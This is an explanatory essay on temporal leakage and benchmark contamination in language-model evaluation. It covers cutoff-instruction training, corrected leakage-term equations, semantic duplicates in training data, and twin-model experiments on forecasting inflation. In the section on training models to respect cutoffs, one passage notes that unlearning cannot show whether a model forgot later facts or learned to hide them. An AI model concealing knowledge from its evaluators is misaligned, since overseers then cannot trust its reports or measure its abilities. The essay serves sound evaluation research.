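If instructions don't work reliably, developers could train models to follow them better. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first shows that the instruction's wording and position affect leakage. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to fewer leaks than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and the instruction worked better before the question than after it. A model that applied the cutoff consistently would respond to these prompts in the same way.

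Ding and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to judge answers. Each training example contains a question, a cutoff and a possible answer. For instance, the question might ask for a description of Twitter as of May 2015, and the answer might mention Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company. GPT-5.4 wrote a critique that points out any facts from after the cutoff and ends with a verdict on whether the answer is acceptable, and the small models learned to reproduce the critique. To teach the models that the verdict depends on the date, they repeated questions about events, setting the cutoff 1, 14 and 30 days before the event. They also varied the wording and position of the instruction, which gave twelve versions of each question.

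After training, the models answered new questions without writing a critique first. The average leakage rate fell by 41.89 percentage points for the smaller model and 37.79 points for the larger one. This is a big improvement for someone who wants a chatbot to describe Twitter as it was in 2015.

This training helps much less with a backtest. Ding and colleagues count a leak when an answer states a later fact, but a forecaster can leak by raising a probability from 50% to 80% without stating any such fact, as the clean explanations in Li and colleagues' experiment suggest. The training also deliberately leaves the model's knowledge in place and teaches it to recognise what it shouldn't use. Even training meant to make a model forget would be hard to trust. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) argues that unless researchers examine what the training removed, they can't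 tell whether the model forgot the later facts or learned to hide them.

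## The condition applied to pretraining and instruction tuning together

A developer who keeps later text out of the training data has no later facts to suppress, provided every training stage excludes that text. He et al., who built the tuned model with a 1999 cutoff described earlier, restate Lemma 1 for two stages in the November 2025 draft of their paper. The idea is useful, but their equations contain mistakes that would mislead anyone who used them to correct a loss.

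### Two indicators and their maximum

For a document r, let Pᵣ be 1 if the pretraining data contain it and 0 if they don't. Let Iᵣ be the same for the instruction-tuning data. Overall membership is the larger of the two:

Tᵣ = max(Pᵣ, Iᵣ)

If the bank's July headline reaches the model only through a user conversation in the tuning data, Pᵣ is 0 and Iᵣ is 1, so Tᵣ is 1 and the headline counts as training text.

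Ludwig and colleagues already count the text from every stage as training data, so the maximum adds nothing to Lemma 1. It is useful in practice because the evidence differs by stage. Crawl dates can show that a page was too late for pretraining, but not what annotators or users supplied afterwards. A model that also went through preference training and reinforcement learning would need four indicators, one for each stage.

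He and colleagues put this Tᵣ into a loss equation. Divided by the expected sample size n, it is

measured loss = true out-of-sample loss − (1/n) · E[Σ Dᵣ (κᵣ − 1) ℓᵣ]

Here κᵣ is the probability that the document is in the training data given that the evaluator chose it, divided by the same probability without that condition. They conclude that there is no leakage if and only if κᵣ = 1, and they require this at each stage.

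### The sign

The draft swaps the measured loss and the target loss. Lemma 1 subtracts the leakage term from the measured loss to get the target loss.

In the earlier example with 1,000 headlines, the target loss was 1.8, the measured loss 1.6 and the leakage term −0.2. If an evaluator knew the leakage term and used the draft's equation to correct the measured loss, they would get 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, doubling the error from 0.2 to 0.4.

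The sign does not depend on whether low or high scores are good, because the lemma holds for any number attached to each document. If the model in that example forecast share prices with 90% accuracy on its training headlines and 60% on the others, its accuracy would be 66% in the population and 72% in the sample. The term would be +6 percentage points, again the measured value minus the target.

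The name "true out-of-sample loss" could also mislead, because the target in the example includes 200 headlines that the model trained on. The name fits if the model trained on none of the population, which is the case He and colleagues have in mind.

### Zero divided by zero

When the cutoff covers both pretraining and instruction tuning, all the training text predates it and all the test documents postdate it. The probability that a test document is in the training data is 0, whether or not the evaluator chose it. The draft's ratio is therefore 0/0, so its condition is undefined for the kind of model that is meant to pass it.

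Lemma 1 avoids this because its ratio uses the probability of the document's actual status. Here that status is "not in the training data", so the ratio is 1/1. The draft's mistake resembles the slip Ludwig and colleagues made about documents written after the model's weights were fixed.

Defining 0/0 as one would fix the ratio for the perfectly separated model, but it would still be wrong everywhere else. In the example with 1,000 headlines, learning that the evaluator chose a headline raises the probability that the model trained on it from 0.2 to 0.4. The draft therefore uses a ratio of 2 for every headline, including the 800 that the model did not train on. This makes the term 1.8, equal to the target loss, so the draft's equation gives a measured loss of 0. Correcting only the sign gives 3.6. The correct measured loss is 1.6, which the equation gives only if those 800 headlines have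 their own ratio of 0.75.

A smaller leak doesn't fix this. If each headline had a one in a thousand chance of being in the training data and selection doubled that chance, the draft's ratio would still be 2 for every headline.

There is also a way to avoid the division. Before Ludwig and colleagues apply Bayes' rule in their proof, they have a difference between two selection probabilities. With the sign turned round to match measured loss minus target loss, it is

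Q(Dᵣ = 1 | Tᵣ = tᵣ) − Q(Dᵣ = 1)

The difference measures how much the document's actual training status changes its chance of selection. If the model certainly did not train on a document, the condition adds no information and the difference is 0. The difference is also 0 for old documents that the evaluator would never choose, since both terms are 0, whereas the ratio would require conditioning on an impossible choice.

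### One headline or a random headline

A statistician might object that separating the dates makes training and selection as dependent as possible. Suppose a collection has 1,000 headlines, 500 from before the cutoff and 500 from after it. The model trained on all of the first group and none of the second, and the evaluator draws 100 from the second. A headline picked at random from the 1,000 has a 0.5 probability of being one the model trained on. If we learn that the evaluator chose it, that probability falls to 0.

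The independence condition applies to each document separately, and a document's date is fixed. The probability that the model was trained on a headline from 31 July is 0, whether or not the evaluator chose it. Training and selection are therefore independent once we know the date, although they are strongly dependent across dates.

The calculation for a random headline is relevant to whether the loss on the 100 chosen headlines also describes the other half of the collection. It probably doesn't, but that doesn't matter to an evaluator who wants to know about new text. In Lemma 1, the older headlines have no weight in the target loss because they have no chance of being selected.

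### Sufficient but not necessary

The draft's "if and only if" is too strong even with the correct ratio, because the leakage term can also be zero when the losses happen to balance. Ludwig and colleagues allow for this when they write that it is enough for the ratios to be uncorrelated with the model's performance.

The "only if" part does hold if the term must be zero whatever the model's losses are, because every ratio must then be one. Suppose a document that the evaluator might choose has a ratio other than one, and a model has a loss of 1 on that document and 0 on all others. The term is then the document's chance of selection times (its ratio minus one), divided by n, which is not zero.

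### When each stage passes on its own

He and colleagues apply the condition to each stage separately. With actual statuses in place of their ratio, this means

Q(Pᵣ = pᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) = Q(Pᵣ = pᵣ) and Q(Iᵣ = iᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) = Q(Iᵣ = iᵣ)

where pᵣ and iᵣ are the actual values. Whether this is enough depends on the documents that are in both sets. The probability that a document is in at least one of them is

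Q(Tᵣ = 1) = Q(Pᵣ = 1) + Q(Iᵣ = 1) − Q(Pᵣ = 1 and Iᵣ = 1)

The last term is there because the first two double-count documents that are in both sets. The same formula holds if we condition every probability on the evaluator's choice. If each stage satisfies the condition separately, the choice leaves the first two terms unchanged. If no document can be in both sets, for example because the developer removed every pretraining document from the tuning data, the last term is 0 with or without conditioning on the choice. The overall probability is then also unchanged, so the two separate conditions are enough.

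The condition can fail for pretraining and instruction tuning together if a document can be in both. Suppose two public files each contain a given headline with probability one half, independently of each other. The developer uses the first file for pretraining and the second for tuning. The evaluator merges the files and tries to remove duplicates, but deletes both copies of any repeated headline instead of one. The sample then consists of the headlines that were in exactly one file.

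| In the pretraining file | In the tuning file | Probability | In the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1/4 | No |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | No |

Half of the sampled headlines are in the pretraining file, the same share as in the population, so the ratio for pretraining is 1. The ratio for tuning is 1 for the same reason. But the model trained on every headline in the sample and only three quarters of those in the population, so the overall membership ratio is 1/(3/4) = 4/3 for training headlines and 0 for headlines in neither file. If the loss is 1.0 on training headlines and 2.0 on the others, the target loss is 1.25 and the measured loss is 1.0. Checking each stage separately would not reveal this error of 0.25.

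Probability textbooks use the same pattern, usually credited to Sergei Bernstein, to show that three events can be independent in pairs but not all together. Here, selection is independent of each coin alone but determined by the two together.

The error is this large because each file covers half the headlines. The share of documents in both sets can't exceed the share in the smaller one, so if each stage meets the condition, the evaluator's choice can't change the overall probability of training by more than that smaller share. If 1% of the headlines are in the tuning data, the change is at most one percentage point, and with the losses above the error is at most 0.01. Someone testing on recent news can probably ignore this error, because few news stories would appear word for word in both sets.

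Conversely, the condition can hold for overall membership but fail for one training stage. Suppose that of 1,000 headlines, 200 are only in the pretraining data, 200 are in both sets and 600 are in neither. A second exposure lowers the loss further, so the losses for these groups are 1.2, 0.8 and 2.0. The evaluator's sample of 100 contains on average 10, 30 and 60 headlines from the three groups.

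The model trained on 40% of the headlines in both the population and the sample, so the overall ratio is one. But tuning headlines make up 20% of the population and 30% of the sample, a ratio of 1.5. The target loss is 1.60 and the measured loss is 1.56. Applying Lemma 1 to the maximum alone would give a leakage term of zero, because the maximum doesn't distinguish one exposure from two.

A condition on both indicators together would catch both failures:

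Q(Pᵣ = pᵣ, Iᵣ = iᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) = Q(Pᵣ = pᵣ, Iᵣ = iᵣ)

The evaluator's choice of document must be independent of the document's entire training history, including both pretraining and instruction tuning. An evaluator can meet this condition by drawing at random from a complete list of documents, without knowing anything about either stage.

### Exclusion from both stages

These failures don't undermine the design that He and colleagues want to justify. If we are certain that a document was in neither the pretraining data nor the tuning data, we can't learn more about its history from the evaluator's choice. The two-file example needs uncertainty about both stages, so the separate conditions work if we are certain about either one.

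He et al. acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may have misjudged some of the tuning examples it screened, and that scanned texts in the pretraining data may be misdated. It seems unlikely that many later headlines got through, but this is hard to rule out completely.

A small leak has a limited effect on the measured loss. Suppose the model trained on 1% of the later headlines, and the evaluator's sampling method raises their share of the sample to 2%. If the loss is 1.0 on training headlines and 2.0 on the rest, the measured loss is 1.98. The target loss over all later headlines is 1.99, so the leakage term is −0.01. The measured loss underestimates the loss on headlines the model has never seen, which is 2.00, by 0.02.

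## A document can be unseen while its information is known

A model's training data may contain the news in a test headline even if it doesn't contain the headline. If the headline reports a bank's July results, for example, the data may include other outlets' stories about those results, translations of those stories or later articles about the bank. To measure how a model does on new text, an evaluator therefore has to rule out these sources as well as the headline.

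### Measured loss, target loss and clean-model loss

In the example with 1,000 headlines, a random draw moves the estimate from 1.6 to the target loss of 1.8, while the 800 headlines outside the training data have an average loss of 2.0. Even 2.0 may be too low an estimate for new text. Suppose that other training texts cover the events behind 400 of those 800 headlines, and that the average of 2.0 combines a loss of 1.7 on these with a loss of 2.3 on the other 400.

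An otherwise identical model might have none of the summer's news in its training data. If all 1,000 headlines are equally hard for that model, its loss on each, called the clean-model loss, is 2.3.

| Quantity | Model | Headlines | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | Actual | 100 found by the search engine | 1.6 |
| Target loss | Actual | All 1,000 | 1.8 |
| Loss outside the training data | Actual | 800 | 2.0 |
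| Clean-model loss | Never trained on the summer's news | All 1,000 | 2.3 |

Lemma 1 relates only the measured loss and the target loss. The clean-model loss depends on how the model would have turned out with different training data, and for most models nobody can measure it without retraining.

### The same news in different words

Ludwig and colleagues define membership by the exact string of characters, so a headline with one changed character counts as a different document. The table applies this definition to the bank's headline.

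| What the training data contain | Tᵣ | What the model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Another outlet's headline with the same figures | 0 | The bank's earnings, but not this headline's wording |
| A German translation | 0 | The earnings, if the model can use them in English |
| An October article recalling that the bank missed its estimate | 0 | The outcome, but perhaps not the figures |
| The headline itself, once in a huge corpus | 1 | Possibly nothing that it can use |

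A paraphrase can lower the loss a good deal even though Tᵣ is 0, because it contains the same names and numbers.

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie separate having a fact from using it. They split w, the fraction by which a leak moves a forecast towards the outcome, into three factors:

w = c · u · κ

Here c is whether the model learned the fact, u is how far it can use the fact in its answer, and κ is close to 1 if the leaked text contained the answer itself and lower if it contained only evidence. If any factor is 0, the leak has no effect. The factors can't be determined from scores alone, and Zhang and Stadie offer them only as an interpretation.

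When the test is a forecast, checking only for the exact document may miss other texts that reveal the outcome. GPT-4o recited 344 descriptions of bills, but a description doesn't state whether the bill passed. Voting records and news reports do, and a model could have trained on those without training on the description.

Information in a confidential document can also appear in a model's training data. The case notes on a defendant may never have left the agency, but a local newspaper may have reported that the defendant was released before trial. A model asked to predict the release from the notes may therefore have been trained on the outcome.

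### What independence between documents leaves out

Assumption 1 treats documents as independent of each other, so the evaluator's choice of a headline is unrelated to whether the training data contain any other text, including a paraphrase, a translation or a later article. Such texts can lower the model's losses, but the assumption rules out any tendency for the evaluator to choose the headlines they help the model predict.

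This is unrealistic for news, because the easiest headlines to find are often about widely covered stories, and the training data are more likely to include another version of those stories.

Suppose the model trained on none of the 1,000 headlines, but its training data contain paraphrases of 200 of them. The loss is 1.5 on those 200 and 2.0 on the others. The search engine favours widely covered stories, so the sample again has 40 headlines from the paraphrased group and 60 from the rest. Every headline is certainly absent from the training data, so every membership ratio is one and Lemma 1 gives a leakage term of zero. But the measured loss is 1.8, while the target loss is 1.9.

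An evaluator could repair the formula by counting a headline as training text if the training data contain its news in any form. The ratios are then 2 and 0.75, as in the original example, and the leakage term has the correct value of −0.1. But two headlines about the same results now always have the same status, so they are no longer independent. Grouping texts by event and treating each event as one document would only partly solve this, because events are also related. For example, a report that high interest rates helped one bank is evidence about how other banks did.

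A random draw doesn't have this problem, because it is also unrelated to the paraphrases. The measured loss would be 1.9 on average, but the clean-model loss would be 2.0, because a random sample includes headlines that the paraphrases made easier.

### Later events as a common cause

Zhang and Stadie explain leakage with a causal diagram built around the date from which the model is supposed to forecast and the date its training data ends. In the running example, these are 31 May and some time in the autumn. Events between the two dates settle the outcome and lead people to write about them. Zhang and Stadie call text written in this period bridge data.

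Later events → outcome

Later events → bridge data → model's forecast

The forecast can match the outcome because both depend on the same events, even if the test question was never in the training data. Deleting the test documents from the corpus doesn't prevent this, because the remaining bridge data report the same events. A developer would have to remove at least everything in the bridge data that bears on the question.

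The value of the bridge data depends on how far an ideal forecaster would revise a forecast after reading them. Suppose the honest forecast is 60% and this is the correct probability. The expected Brier score is then 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the bridge data include the outcome, the score falls to 0. If they contain only hints, which are equally likely to move the forecast to 80% or to 40%, the expected score is 0.20. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the revision, 0.2².

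Bridge data with no bearing on the question can't improve the expected score. If training on them moves the forecast up or down by ten percentage points at random, the expected score gets worse by 0.01. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a better score as evidence that the model used the leaked information, provided nothing else differs between the two models.

They call the improvement inflation:

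inflation = clean-model loss − measured loss

They calculate it over questions whose outcomes were settled before the training data ended. Strictly, their main definition uses the loss that the actual model would have if it relied only on legitimate information. The two definitions give the same value if a model retrained without the bridge data would have the same loss.

Inflation compares two models on the same documents, while the leakage term compares two sets of documents under the same model. In the table of losses above, inflation is 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7 and the leakage term is −0.2. The target loss of 1.8 divides the inflation into two parts:

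2.3 − 1.6 = (2.3 − 1.8) + (1.8 − 1.6) = 0.5 + 0.2

Drawing the headlines at random removes the 0.2 but not the 0.5, because the 0.5 comes from what the model learned.

The leakage term and inflation can point in opposite directions. In the earlier example of the over-sampled technical reports, training had lowered the loss on each report from 4.0 to 3.0, and the measured loss was 2.4 against a target loss of 2.2. A clean model would have a loss of 0.4 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 2.8 on the same sample. The leak therefore lowered the measured loss by 0.4, but that loss was still 0.2 above the target loss for the population.

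For next year's news, the clean-model loss is usually a better guide than the target loss. It is imperfect because the actual model will legitimately have information about this summer when it predicts next year's headlines.

### Duplicates in meaning

The best data on how often a training corpus repeats test material in different words come from programming and logic benchmarks. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model with a published corpus, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. For instance, MBPP includes a task to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contains a differently written program that does the same.

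They searched all of the data from the later training stages but only 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the training texts closest to each test question. A language model then judged which of these were duplicates, and a stronger model checked the pairs it had flagged.

The corpus contained semantic duplicates of all the MBPP problems and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Its reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since corrected this. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form.

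The MBPP result is unsurprising, because its tasks are so basic that any large collection of code will include them. The CodeForces figure is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues call it a lower bound, since they searched only part of the corpus and their judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs the researchers had marked as non-duplicates. With 100 or more pairs per problem, a few such errors could make a problem seem to have a duplicate when it has none. The second check should catch many of these errors, but perhaps not all.

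Searching for matching strings would have missed nearly all the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tried the filters that developers describe in their model documentation and some standard alternatives. The best single filter, which looks for 50 matching characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of those pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues divided each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves. The table gives its accuracy in percent, with ranges where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

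| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Exact copies: same half | Exact copies: other half | Semantic duplicates: same half | Semantic duplicates: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on the half it hadn't trained on, so the gain can't come from knowing the answers to particular questions. It probably learned how to approach MuSR problems, with help from Claude's solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the gains mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks. That conclusion is uncertain because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark related to MuSR. For MBPP, training on semantic duplicates did raise accuracy on a related benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3%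 to 67.0%. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to use a realistic number of duplicates. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, including four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions, and compared them with versions fine-tuned on clean data. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated versions scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on the duplicated questions and 10 to 11 points higher on the rest of MuSR. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on the rest arose because the clean version had got worse.

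Calling this "realistic" is generous, because the rate of four in 10,000 comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks are unusually common, while MuSR has no known duplicates in the corpus. The researchers also duplicated 125 questions at once, so one training example in twenty was a MuSR problem.

In all three models, the lead was 3 to 6 points larger on the duplicated questions. This suggests that a reworded copy helps with that particular question, beyond teaching the model how to solve similar ones. This is the most relevant result for news, where most of the benefit would have to come from reworded copies of the same headline, because one bank's earnings reveal little about another's.

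### Whether forecasting skill can be recovered

*The Memorization Problem* defends a strong version of the view that backtests may be unable to show how well a model forecasts, because information can leak through so many texts. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu are less concerned with overlap between particular texts than with what they call functional lookahead bias, where the input contains only old information but later events have shaped the weights that process it. For example, a model trained only on text up to 2007 might call a housing article from that year optimistic, while one also trained on accounts of the 2008 crash might call it negative.

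Their argument has four premises:

1. The researcher wants the counterfactual answer, meaning the one that the same model would have given if its training data had ended on the date of the question.
2. The actual model trained on later text, and this text could change its answer.
3. An instruction such as "use only data before 2010" leaves the weights as they are. It affects the answer in a way that the researcher can't observe.
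4. For every possible answer, there are some weights that would produce it.

Suppose the model is told to ignore later information and answers "good" to the Kodak headline. By the fourth premise, the counterfactual model could have weights that produce either "good" or "bad". The researcher would observe the same thing in both cases, so the researcher can't infer anything about the counterfactual answer from the observed one. A correct answer may come from skill or recall, and a wrong answer may be a real mistake or an imitation of what people believed at the time. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the same argument applies to each answer. It also applies to a model fine-tuned to forget later information.

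The second premise limits the argument. Later events don't change which company names appear in a document, so a model can safely extract those names from old text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that some tasks only look this simple. Listing the risks mentioned in a 2007 earnings call requires judging what counts as a risk, and knowledge of the crash that followed could affect that judgement.

The fourth premise is true, but it doesn't show that the answer reveals nothing about what the counterfactual model would say. It is about weights that could exist, but the counterfactual model has to come from training the same design on the earlier part of the same data. If the later text is a small part of the corpus, the two models will probably agree on many questions, so the actual model's answer is some evidence of the counterfactual model's. Lopez-Lira and colleagues avoid assuming any such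 link because outsiders can't verify it. This is reasonable for GPT-4o but less so for a small open model, which researchers could retrain without the later text.

Their experiments support the more modest claim that instructions are unreliable. They told GPT-4o to use only knowledge up to 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter. Its answers about whether growth exceeded 2.5% were correct for 97.6% of quarters before the artificial cutoff and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its real cutoff, accuracy was 40%. The 40% probably represents two correct answers out of five, since the test period ended in February 2025, but the near-perfect results for the years after 2010 are convincing on their own.

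Zhang and Stadie prove a similar result for average scores. If a model's Brier score on old questions is 0.16, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.16 to 1, and scoring more questions doesn't narrow the range. The upper end is unrealistic, because always answering 50% scores 0.25, but the scores alone can't rule it out. However, Zhang and Stadie argue that researchers can estimate the average inflation with one outside reference, such as a second model known to be free of leakage, if certain assumptions hold. This doesn't contradict Lopez-Lira and colleagues, whose proof uses only the model's own answers. The estimate still wouldn't show which individual forecasts were free of leakage.

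Gao and colleagues test for the bias instead of trying to remove it. Their test requires only the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token of its answer. A positive result is useful, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a negative one doesn't prove that the model has no later knowledge, because a different prompt might reveal it.

Some researchers instead mask the text by replacing names, dates and numbers with placeholders. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a masked earnings call from the furniture company Ethan Allen, and it identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also named the right company for every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Their conclusion that masking fails whenever the model can identify the company is slightly too strong. A model can recognise a company without the company's later history changing the answer, as they acknowledge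 when they discuss patterns that stay the same over time. Still, a researcher who relies on masking would have to show that the answer doesn't depend on that history.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore recommend making data from after the cutoff the main test of a model, instead of a small check on earlier results. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time before the cutoff and 60% after it, with thousands of questions before and only 50 after. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss a real 10-point gap more than half the time.

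Their recommendation depends on the cutoff being correct for every stage of training. They write that there is no evidence that preference training extends a model's knowledge, but tuning data can be newer than pretraining data, as with Llama 2. If the tuning data for the model in the running example included the summer's news, testing that model on July headlines is a backtest.

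## How much leaked text lowers the measured loss

A leak lowers the measured loss by the share of test documents that leaked times the average drop in loss on those documents. In the earlier invented example, ten of the 100 headlines had leaked and the loss on each dropped by 0.92, so the measured loss fell by about 0.09. To measure the drop in practice, researchers plant test material in a model's training data and compare the model with one trained without it.

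### Copies of a test set in pretraining

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues pretrained small models on a web crawl mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The set contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a single copy made up about one token in 500 of the training data for the smallest model and one in 5,000 for the largest.

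The researchers measured each model's loss on the solutions, given the problems. For each number of copies, they fitted a curve to the losses of the different model sizes:

loss = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and E, C₀ and α are fitted constants. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so E, called the irreducible error, is the loss that no amount of computing power could get below. For clean training data, the estimate of E was 3.594. With one copy of the test set in the training data, almost every model had a loss below 3.594. With 316 copies, the estimate fell to 0.0347.

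One copy of the test set probably lowered the loss, but not by much. Taken literally, the results imply that one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited computing power would, but this depends on a shaky estimate of 3.594 for the lowest loss that clean models can reach. The estimate extrapolates from five small models, each trained once, using a curve with three free constants. It also corresponds to a perplexity of 36, which seems high as a lower limit for mathematical solutions full of predictable notation. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe the losses with ten copies or fewer as close to those of the clean models, so the clean models must already have been near the supposed limit. The loss fell much further at around 100 copies, where the models also began to solve many more of the problems.

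Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When the researchers trained for up to 16 times longer on fresh web pages, the loss on MATH kept falling for models with few copies in their data but rose for models with many. Extra training stopped helping at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model, 10 for the next size up and 1 for the 93-million-parameter model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that fresh text dilutes the leak. This fits Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, where the effect of five copies had nearly vanished after 25 billion tokens.

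Dilution by later training text makes one stray copy early in a huge corpus less of a concern. It does less to reduce the effect of text from after the cutoff, because that text tends to enter training late, through continued pretraining or tuning, and little new text follows it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the test problems. The largest model solved at most 0.04% of the reworded problems, no matter how many copies of the originals it had trained on. The researchers conclude that the gains came from memorising exact wording, but the clean model solved just as few, because models this small can barely do mathematics. Training on the originals may still have lowered the loss on the reworded versions without producing any correct answers. The Olmo 3 experiments described earlier used a much more capable model and did find a benefit from reworded copies.

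Scoring generated answers can also miss a leak that measuring loss would detect. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the accuracy of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, to the level of clean models, because a single wrong token can lead the model away from a memorised solution. Measuring loss involves no random choices, since the evaluator supplies the correct text at every step.

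The Hubble models (2026), by Wei and colleagues, provide a similar comparison for question answering. One model's pretraining data contained test documents, each repeated up to 256 times, and its twin was trained in the same way without them. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie re-analysed the published accuracies, correcting for the difference between the two models on documents that neither had seen. The contaminated model's advantage was 1.1 percentage points for documents with one copy, about 21 points with 16 copies, and 40.3 points with 256. The one-copy figure could be chance, but the advantage grew with the number of copies across all five doses tested, and five values in random order would have a 1 in 120 chance of showing that pattern.

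### Twin models that differ only in the outcomes

Leaked news rarely appears as 256 copies of one document, and it can help a model forecast even if the model doesn't recite it. Zhang and Stadie therefore ran their own experiment on forecasting. They made two versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 35 billion parameters, by continuing its training. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

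They chose 988 questions on which the original model was clearly uncertain from the archive of ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. They then wrote news-style documents about these questions. Both twins trained on 95 million tokens, a mixture of these documents and ordinary public text. One twin's documents included the outcome of each question. The other twin, the control, got the same documents with the outcomes removed, matched for source, topic and length.

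The control matters because the documents were useful even without the outcomes. On the questions they covered, the control twin's Brier score was 0.036 better than the original model's. Comparing the leaky twin with the original model would have counted this legitimate improvement as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents, so questions at every dose were about equally hard and two training runs could test all five doses. To get a forecast, they gave the twin a fixed prompt with a few worked examples and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

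The leaky twin's loss on its documents was 0.76 per token lower than the control's, so it gave the average token about twice as much probability as the control did. Its forecasts changed less, moving towards the actual outcome by an average of 13.9 percentage points on questions with 64 documents.

The gain in Brier score (the inflation defined in the previous section) was effectively zero (−0.003) with no documents, about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. Even the largest of these gains is moderate, since always answering 50% scores 0.25. In El Lahib and colleagues' retrieval experiment, putting pages that gave away the answer in the prompt improved the score by 0.134. That experiment used different models and questions, but it's plausible that a model uses a fact in its prompt better than one it has to recall.

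Of the planted outcomes, 83% were "no", and the leaky twin learned to lean towards "no" in general. That lean does not explain the gains, because it would also have produced gains on questions without documents, and none appeared there.

### Why a partial leak brings most of the gain

Zhang and Stadie's formula follows from their assumption, described earlier, that a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome. With p for the honest forecast and o for the outcome, 1 or 0:

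leaked forecast = (1 − w) · p + w · o

Subtracting o shows that the remaining distance to the outcome is (1 − w) times the original distance:

leaked forecast − o = (1 − w) · (p − o)

The Brier score squares this distance, so the leaked error is (1 − w)² times the clean error, and the gain is what has disappeared:

gain = (p − o)² − (1 − w)² · (p − o)² = (p − o)² · w(2 − w)

Suppose a model would forecast 30% without leakage, and the event happens. Its squared error would be 0.49. A leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 65%, and reduces the error by 0.3675, to 0.1225. This is 75% of the reduction the model would get from a forecast of 100%, because halving the distance to the outcome divides the squared error by four.

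The formula also predicts that leakage helps most on questions with surprising outcomes. If the forecast without the leak had been 90%, its error would be 0.01, and the same leak would reduce it by only 0.0075. An average leakage rate for a whole test is therefore a poor guide to the bias, which also depends on which questions leaked.

To test this, Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into five equal groups by the control twin's error. They estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved, without using the measured gains. With 64 documents per question, the gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The predicted gain matched the measured gain within the margin of error in four of the five groups with 16 documents and in three of the five with 64. Sorting the questions by information available before the outcome gave similar results.

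The formula's largest error was in the hardest group, where it overpredicted the gain. Using the overall w estimate of 0.42, it predicted a gain of 66% of the clean error, but the actual gain was 29%. That corresponds to a w of only 0.16, compared with about 0.5 elsewhere. Perhaps a few planted reports aren't enough to overturn a confident expectation. Zhang and Stadie consider it safer for a correction to err in this direction, since it won't make the model look better than it is. However, it would make a good forecaster look worse than it is on hard questions.

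The formula also seems to be inaccurate at low doses. The table gives their estimates of w and the share of the clean error that each should remove under the formula.

| Documents per question | Estimated w | Predicted share of error removed | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 42% | about 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 55% | about 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.42 | 66% | 0.063 |

Since the doses were random, the clean error should be about the same in each row. The gain from one document should then be nearly two thirds of the gain from 64, but it was about a sixth. One possible reason is that a single document mostly moved forecasts on easy questions, where there was little to gain. Whatever the cause, an estimate of w from a light leak shouldn't be used in the formula to correct a score. The experiment also tested only one base model, trained with LoRA.

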